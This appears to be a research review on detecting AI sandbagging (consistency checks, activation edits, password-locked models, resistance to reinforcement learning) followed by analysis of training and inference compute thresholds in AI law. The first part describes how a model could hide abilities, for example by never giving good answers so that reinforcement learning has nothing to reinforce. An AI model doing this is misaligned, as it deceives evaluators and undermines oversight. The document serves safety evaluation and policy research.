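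Lin and colleagues report that C³ gave a usable signal where other methods based only on a model's answers failed, both for models told to sandbag and for models trained to do so. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* reports that a consistency check caught 67% of sandbagging cases while wrongly flagging 5% of honest ones.

The check's usefulness depends on how common sandbagging is. If 50 of 1,000 cases were sandbagging, the check would flag about 34 of those 50 and about 48 honest cases, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

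The assumption about honest models is also questionable. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) describes an unrelated method, also called C3, that uses consistency across contexts to judge an answer's credibility. In ordinary models, stable answers are more likely to be correct, so an honest model that is guessing may also change its answer when the wording changes. To separate guessing from pretending, an evaluator needs to know how inconsistent an honest model of similar ability would be on the same questions. Cedar would be a hard test, because a model that closely imitates a weaker one may be just as consistent as that weaker model.

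*Playing dumb* uses a simpler comparison, between biosecurity questions written formally, like part of a test, and casually, like an ordinary user's question. Frontier models scored over 50% differently on the two versions, but only when the system prompt told them to sandbag. As with other comparisons of this kind, a model may recognise both versions as tests.

### Editing the model's internal state

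A newer approach changes a model's activations while it answers. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) made each of three small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) sandbag in four ways, including by prompting, fine-tuning on wrong answers and reinforcement learning.

For each layer, they averaged the hidden states from 40 questions when the model was answering honestly and again when it was sandbagging. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v. They then edited the hidden state h of the sandbagging model at one layer:

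h′ = h + (t − h · v) v

Here h · v is how far the state lies along that direction, and t is the average value in honest runs. The edit replaces the sandbagging value with the honest one and leaves everything else unchanged. The measure of success is recovery, the share of the shortfall that the edit removes. For example, if a model scores 90% when honest, 30% when sandbagging and 84% after the edit, the edit restores 54 of the 60 lost percentage points, a recovery of 90%.

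A single edit recovered at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 runs. The median recovery was 96%. The result depended heavily on which layer was edited. Tan and colleagues propose that early layers record that the model should answer wrongly, and a later layer uses that record to choose the answer. If the edit comes too early, later layers write the record again, and if it comes too late, the model has already chosen.

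The edit failed in all 15 runs with the remaining type of sandbagging, in which further training had changed the model's whole internal state across many layers. Another method restored full accuracy in those runs by inserting the stored results of processing the password into the model's attention. This has the same effect as putting the password in the prompt, so the recovery was expected. Surprisingly, a wrong password of the same format worked equally well, apparently because the models had learned to respond to anything that looked like a password.

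To test for sandbagging with the edit, an evaluator would need honest runs from the same model to calculate v, and anyone who could get those would already know the model's capability. Tan and colleagues leave building the edit without honest runs to future work. They also used only multiple-choice questions, mostly from an easy science test.

### What locked models can stand for

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers trained or instructed to underperform. A model that deliberately underperformed without such training or instructions could be easier or harder to catch.

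A scheming model might be easier to catch because it would have to work out when to underperform, on which tasks and by how much. It would probably do some of this in its written reasoning, where a monitor could read it. Cedar and Oak didn't have to work this out because training had already given them the policy. They may not internally represent themselves as underperforming at all, which would put them somewhere between a badly prompted model and a scheming one. If so, probes and direct questions could work better on a model that represents its underperformance more clearly.

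A model that underperforms on purpose might be harder to catch than a password-locked one, because its underperformance would be part of a wider aim and it could adapt when evaluators tried to undo it. A password lock is a learned response to a piece of text. Training on one example has removed such a lock, and a wrong password has opened one, which may show that these locks are shallow.

Researchers can't easily close this gap by building a model that lies more realistically. *Did you lie?* points out that if lying means asserting something one believes to be false, researchers have to prove that the model believes its statement is false, which already requires a way of detecting lies.

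*Propensities Please* describes an experiment that comes closer to a model deciding for itself whether to do badly. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about a dangerous-capability test. According to the documents, models that do too well lose much of their ability and get duller work, and the two models this had happened to were soon retired. Before each question, a note told the model that it had reached the limit of 10 correct answers and needed to do badly on this one to stay deployed.

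The researchers count an answer as sandbagging only if it is wrong, the same model got the question right without the note, and another model judges from the full transcript that the error was deliberate. These conditions exclude most honest mistakes. But the researchers still supply the reason to underperform, so any sandbagging they found would not be unprompted.

### Whether a model could resist the training

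Training on correct examples leaves a model little room to resist, because the examples are fixed. Reinforcement learning instead depends on the model's own answers. GRPO, for example, compares each answer with the others in its group, so if every answer fails, training has nothing to reinforce. A model could therefore keep its ability hidden by never producing a good answer. Its training curve would be flat, as it would be for an honest model that can't do the task.

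Jang and colleagues tested whether this could happen in practice. Their version of Qwen3-14B normally passed about 65% of a set of programming tests, but only about 20% when it saw signs of a safety test. Reinforcement learning brought back much of the ability in weakly locked versions but not in strongly locked ones. On biosecurity questions, a locked model became less accurate during training that rewarded accuracy, but it became more accurate in contexts it had learned to treat as harmless.

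Supervised training on correct examples reversed all of this, in 10 training steps on the biosecurity questions and about 100 on the programming tests. The programming examples were filtered for quality and came from a model less than a third the size of the one being trained, so the teacher doesn't have to be stronger than its student.

The researchers had trained these models to resist. In separate tests, they gave frontier models information about their own training without teaching them to underperform. Some models reasoned explicitly about holding back, and they did so more often when they found the information in their working environment than when it was in the system prompt. Jang and colleagues think the frontier models were able to make such plans but lacked a tendency to act on them.

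Models may be able to resist supervised training too. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model could do well on tasks where it recognises that it is being trained, such as those with easily checked answers, and continue to underperform on others. In Oak's case, ability brought out on one task did not always carry over to the next, even though nobody had trained Oak to recognise when it was being trained.

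The method also requires a correct example, which is easy to supply for a billing repair but perhaps impossible for open-ended research. Without one, evaluators would have to use reinforcement learning, if they can judge the results, or train the model on other tasks and hope the improvement carries over.

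## Inference compute in law and regulation

The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for dangerous abilities. Which developers this covers depends largely on a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a legal duty applies. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the main thresholds and found that they all count the computation used to train a model and that none attaches a duty to inference.

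### What current laws count

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold does because of its capabilities or impact.

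The EU count is cumulative and covers the computation a developer uses to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating training text with another model, so it already includes some inference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that gives its authors' own views, notes that this is hard to measure. For example, if a model writes 100 responses so that the developer can keep the best one, it is unclear whether to count the computation for one response or for all 100. The computation used to answer customers after release does not count.

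California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Because the revenue test applies to the company, developers of equally capable models can have different duties. New York and Illinois use the same two tests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

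| Law | Training compute | Revenue test | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | In force, with enforcement since August 2 |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 10^26 operations | $500 million a year for most duties | Enacted |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | None | Revoked |

The EU rules became enforceable in August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

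The future of the state laws is less certain. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a proposal by two members of Congress that would stop states for three years from enforcing laws on AI model development.

### How much training extra inference can replace

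A training threshold works only as long as training compute predicts what a model can do. If a model trained with less compute can catch up by reasoning longer or making more attempts, its developer can stay below the threshold and still sell a model as capable as one above it.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) contains the best-known estimate of this trade-off. Using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute usually replaces about a 100-fold increase in training compute, after which performance tends to level off. The trade-off extends further in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference compute replaces a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

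These figures come from an analysis that Epoch AI published in July 2023, more than a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate them with experiments in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and someone selects the best. That method works well when a program can check the answers, which helps explain the larger figures for mathematics and coding. They also warn that such experiments were not designed to measure savings in training compute. The figures are rough and may not describe a current model that reasons at length within one attempt.

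A newer estimate comes from Fernando Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 analysis, written during a fellowship at MIRI. To score 70% on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14.

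| Estimate | Extra inference | Training compute replaced |
|---|---|---|
| General tasks, July 2023 | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Mathematics and coding, July 2023 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| GPQA-Diamond, August 2026 | About 14 times, in tokens | About 10 times |

The last row probably overstates how much compute the substitution takes. A model trained with a tenth of the compute usually has fewer parameters, so each of its tokens takes less arithmetic. The comparison also pools many models, and better training methods in the newer ones could account for part of the result.

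In a more extreme example from Ord, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. This is well past the point where the general estimate levels off. The example is more plausible for mathematics and coding, but even there it assumes a slightly larger gain from inference than the 2023 figures.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose closing the loophole by converting extra inference into training compute and adding it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP to answer a request. If a developer raises this to 10^15, they treat the increase as equivalent to 100 times more training, which takes the model to 10^26 and over the EU threshold. (They call the increase three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

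The larger problem is the proposal's starting point of 10^11 FLOP. By the usual rules of thumb, a model trained efficiently with 10^24 FLOP has about 90 billion parameters and uses roughly 10^11 FLOP to generate a single token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 times as much. Taken literally, the proposal would put almost any model of this size over the EU threshold as soon as it wrote a few paragraphs. A workable version would have to define a normal answer for each kind of task, and regulators would have to revise those definitions as models changed.

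### Whether to keep the training threshold

Caparelli Piochi takes the most critical view, arguing in *The Inference Gap*, an ICML 2026 poster, that a model's capability now depends on how much inference it gets as well as on its weights, so a law based only on training leaves out half of the system. The main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 even though its developer trained it with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold.

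The example shows that a very capable model can fall below the threshold. It is weaker evidence about the effect of inference compute, because o1 also reasons at length before it answers, so efficient training could explain the match with o1 just as well.

In a report that the research organisation GovAI published as his own view, Ord accepts that inference weakens training thresholds but would keep them. The most capable systems probably still combine heavy training with heavy inference, so a training threshold still covers them. Heavy inference also limits how widely a model can be used. If each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks. This limit offers little protection when one success is enough, as it might be for someone seeking information about a biological weapon, and Ord says the risk could rise in that case.

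MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and oversight for those above 10^22. Ruiloba Portilla tested training thresholds much lower than those in current law, and found that models with more training scored higher at every token budget and that the gains from extra tokens shrank in every period studied. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds remain useful.

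The finding that gains shrink is the less certain of the two because the graphs pool different models. A ban also leaves less room for error than a reporting duty. If 14 times more tokens make up for ten times less training, a group that stays just under 10^24 FLOP can achieve some of the results the ban is meant to prevent. Ruiloba Portilla accepts that the thresholds should allow for such a jump.

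In the same analysis, the greater concern is inference that developers use to produce training data. A model can reason at length, and its developer can then train a new model of similar size to give the same answers without the reasoning. Ruiloba Portilla calculates that the cost of reaching a given score on one set of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, so such data is becoming much cheaper to produce. The EU's cumulative count should include at least some of this inference, if the developer reports it.

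Erben and colleagues would not count inference after release toward the threshold. They reason that users decide how much inference a model gets, while the threshold is aimed at developers. This reasoning fits a model whose weights anyone can download, but it fits much less well when the developer also runs the model, trains it to reason at length, and sells the effort settings and token budgets.

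Erben and colleagues also recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models and the Commission has time to examine each one properly. The drawback is that more models would fall below the threshold, and extra inference could make some of them as capable as models above it. Erben and colleagues rely on the Commission's power to classify such models individually. To use that power, the Commission has to find out about the model and test it with enough inference to reveal what it can do.

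*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, argues for using a training compute threshold as a first filter. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, and outsiders can check it afterwards. Because reaching the threshold costs millions of dollars, the rule doesn't affect universities and small companies. Crossing it only triggers a closer look, such as an evaluation, and the article doesn't treat the amount of compute as a measure of danger. Most of the evidence about inference compute is compatible with using the threshold this way, since a filter can be useful without catching everything. But the evidence also shows that a model below the threshold isn't necessarily safe.

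### What an inference threshold could count

A legislator who wanted to cover inference directly would first have to choose what to add up.

| Unit | What it would catch | Where it would go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One task | Long agent runs, such as an extended hacking attempt | Some harmful tasks need few tokens, and many long tasks are harmless |
| One user | Someone who makes thousands of attempts | A user can open several accounts, and a large company could exceed the limit through normal work |
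| A model's total use | Models that many people use | It misses a dangerous model with few users |
| Compute available to a developer | Companies that could run many agents at once | It doesn't show what they run |

Take the third option, and set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP to match the EU's figure for training. The large agent run from the earlier worked example, with 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each, takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP for the weights alone. Dividing one by the other gives

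10^25 / (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million runs

Ordinary chat use would also reach the threshold. The same model, with 40 billion active parameters, uses 8 × 10^13 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer, so it would reach the threshold after 125 billion answers. If 200 million users each asked ten questions a day, that would take about two months.

Total inference compute is a poor measure of risk. Those 2.5 million runs could be 2.5 million companies each having a billing program repaired, or one group making 2.5 million attempts to break into a power grid. A total of 10^25 operations in training indicates a very capable model, because they all go into one set of weights and each step builds on the last. The same total in use indicates a popular model, because the operations are spread over separate, mostly unrelated tasks.

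A model's popularity matters to some extent, because a fault in a widely used model can affect many people. The AI Act already allows the Commission to consider a model's reach when classifying it. But the number of users measures reach more directly than FLOP do, because FLOP also rise when one customer gives an agent a long job.

A limit on the compute used for each task is closer to safety researchers' concerns, because some abilities appear only in long runs. But the length of a run is only loosely related to its danger. A proof in pure mathematics might take billions of tokens, while a model that has already learned a dangerous recipe could write it out in a few hundred. A limit on each user would restrict someone who makes thousands of short attempts, which a limit on each task would miss, but it would also restrict a hospital or software company with many staff on one account.

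The last option is to measure how much compute a developer could run. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 FLOP per second. At that speed, a cluster could perform 25 of the large agent runs every second and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours. Real clusters run below their maximum, but the maximum is known in advance and doesn't depend on how the work is divided into tasks.

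This is the most practical of the four for choosing which companies to examine. It is also the least specific to inference, since the same chips can train models. Like California's revenue test, it measures a company's size, so it would overlook a small group that rents enough computing power for one dangerous job.

### What a regulator could check

To apply a threshold, a regulator also needs evidence it can verify. For training compute, Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report two estimates, one based on the model's parameters and data and the other on the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, but a difference of more than a factor of ten would suggest that something is wrong.

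This cross-check works less well for inference, because the amount of arithmetic a chip does in an hour can vary widely with how many requests it serves together. A regulator who found a tenfold difference between token counts and chip hours would not know whether the provider had lied or had received few requests.

| Evidence | What it can show | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared token counts | How many tokens the provider says it processed | Outsiders can't easily check hidden reasoning or discarded attempts |
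| Billing records | Tokens charged to each account | A company's own use may not produce a bill, and one person can hold several accounts |
| Data centre records | Which customer used how many chips, and for how long | They don't show what the work was for, and many data centres are abroad |
| Logs kept by the chips | What kind of work a chip did | No complete system is ready for use |

Billing records are the easiest place for a regulator to start. Ansari examined four large providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) and found that all of them already record tokens for each request, with separate figures for reasoning and cached input. A regulator could require these records fairly soon. They may be inaccurate, however, because a provider that wants to stay below a threshold has a reason to report too few tokens, and the audits described earlier mostly look for providers that report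 too many.

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling inference, and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. The rating covers only whether the technology exists, not whether it can withstand someone trying to defeat it. Ansari finds no mechanism adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. Most of the ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five.

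Cloud companies can see which customers use large numbers of chips. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring them to identify those customers, much as banks must identify theirs. But about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments. The cloud company and the AI developer may also be closely linked or the same business, in which case the cloud company would not be an independent source of information. Records of where a request went are also limited. Ansari notes that they show which region accepted the request but not which chips processed it.

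In principle, chips could keep their own logs for inspectors to read. Erben and colleagues describe such a proposal but say that the technology is not yet available and would need cooperation from chipmakers and governments around the world. According to an earlier paper by Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), monitoring can currently distinguish training from inference by the pattern of computation, but this may stop working as the two become more alike. Some training already resembles inference, since reinforcement learning has a model write large numbers of answers.

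Measuring electricity wouldn't fill the gap soon. Ansari rated it the least developed of the 20 mechanisms and found no provider that reports the energy used for each request. None of these records would cover a model that someone runs on their own computer.

### How to stay under a fixed number

Even perfect records would leave a fixed inference threshold easy to avoid, because the amount of arithmetic a task needs is not fixed.

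Suppose a law applied to any task that took more than 10^18 FLOP. With attention included and nothing cached, the large agent run takes 8.1 × 10^18 FLOP, so the law would apply. If the provider caches 95% of the input, the same run takes 6 × 10^17 FLOP and falls below the threshold, although the agent reads the same text and produces the same result. This can happen without anyone trying to evade the law, since providers cache text to save money.

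Caching changes the total for a whole model in the same way. With attention included, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.2 million uncached runs or nearly 17 million cached ones. Whoever sets a threshold would have to specify whether it counts the arithmetic actually done or the arithmetic a standard method would have needed. Counting the arithmetic done rewards efficiency, while the standard-method count is easier to compare between providers but doesn't measure the computation they performed.

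The EU's compute threshold counts floating-point operations, while California's also counts integer operations. Providers can run some models largely on integer arithmetic, so an inference rule that copied the EU's wording could leave out most of those models' computation.

Splitting the work is even simpler. A user could divide the uncached run into ten smaller jobs, each taking about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, and pass notes from one to the next. The results might be slightly worse if an agent lost track of earlier steps. Splitting wouldn't affect the results of repeated independent attempts at the same problem, which are among the methods behind the estimates of how inference replaces training. A regulator could add up all the jobs on one account, but the user could then spread them across several accounts or providers, or run some on a model at home.

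Training thresholds have some of these problems too. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research which found that these improvements have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, training with 10^25 FLOP would achieve as much after three years as training with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP did at the start. But a training run is one large project that a company plans for months. It is much harder to divide among unconnected users than a set of requests, and a regulator can test the finished weights.

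### Testing at stated budgets

A law could require developers to test a model with a stated amount of inference compute, rather than count inference after the fact. Ord suggests this as an addition or alternative to compute thresholds. A regulator would classify a model by what it can do in an evaluation that allows a large inference budget. Ord thinks that the AI Act permits this, because the Commission can already classify models by capability, but that California's law does not.

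Caparelli Piochi has a more detailed plan with three parts:

- Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for a single call to the model.
- They would run tests for dangerous abilities at that budget.
- For high-risk uses, they would keep full logs of the model's reasoning and let auditors see them on request.

The second proposal addresses a real weakness, since a developer can test a model at one budget and later sell it with a larger one. A law could require new tests whenever the maximum rises. The first proposal is too narrow for agents, because a limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens per call still allows 8 million tokens in a job with 500 calls. The declaration should cover a whole task. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that declared budgets mean less for models anyone can download, because the developer doesn't control how people run them, and suggests a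 written disclosure with the model instead.

The duty would have to cover all the limits on a run, not just the token budget, and how many runs reached them. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a score can level off because the test limits the number of turns or the time, rather than because more computation has stopped helping. A developer could state a budget of 50 million tokens but stop every run after an hour.

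Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show how they meet the AI Act's requirements. Ord points out that the Code requires them to take inference compute into account. Under its safety chapter, they must elicit a model's abilities with methods at least as good as the state of the art, to reduce the risk of underestimating the model or missing sandbagging. The methods the chapter mentions include fine-tuning, providing tools and changing the amount of inference compute. Developers should also try to match what realistic misusers could get out of the model.

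The Code covers the resources for this level of testing in a separate measure, which requires developers to give the people responsible for managing risk adequate staff, money, information and computing power (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026).

The Code leaves the size of the budget to the developer's judgement. A dispute about whether a test was thorough enough would depend on what counts as the state of the art, which changes every few months. The Code also has limited legal weight, because only formal technical standards would create a legal presumption that a developer who follows them is complying. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which presents the Code as a practical substitute.

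A regulator could make the duty more concrete without writing a token count into the law. It could require tests at the largest budget the developer sells, and also at the budget a well-funded attacker could afford, if that is larger. The results would include scores at several budgets, so the regulator could see whether scores were still rising with budget. Test budgets could then grow as prices fell, without a change in the law.

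This approach brings back the problem of sandbagging. Erben and colleagues list it among the weaknesses of thresholds based on benchmark scores, since a developer could train or prompt a model to do badly. A model might also do so without its developer's knowledge. Training compute avoids this problem because a model cannot reduce the count by answering badly. That is a good reason to keep a compute threshold to decide who must run the tests, and to use the tests to decide what safeguards the model needs.

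### Why the law needs resources and not effort

A rule about how hard a model tried would be almost impossible to apply. A regulator would need to know what the model is capable of, compare that with its performance in one run, and show that the difference came from the model's behaviour rather than bad luck or a poor prompt. The developer could dispute every step. By contrast, records can settle most disputes about the tokens, chips, money and time the developer provided.

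Effort is also the wrong thing to limit, because danger doesn't increase with it. Suppose one model finds a way into a bank's computers with 900 tokens and another needs 40 million. The first is more dangerous even though it did less work, because anyone can afford to use it. A third model that spends 40 million tokens and fails has done no harm.

Legal duties fall on companies, which control the resources. A developer can give a test more tokens, better tools and repeated attempts, or fine-tune the model on correct examples, and an inspector can check the records to see whether it did. But the model could still underperform on purpose, making the score wrong even though the developer met its duty. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat compliance with an elicitation rule as proof that the model lacks the ability being tested.
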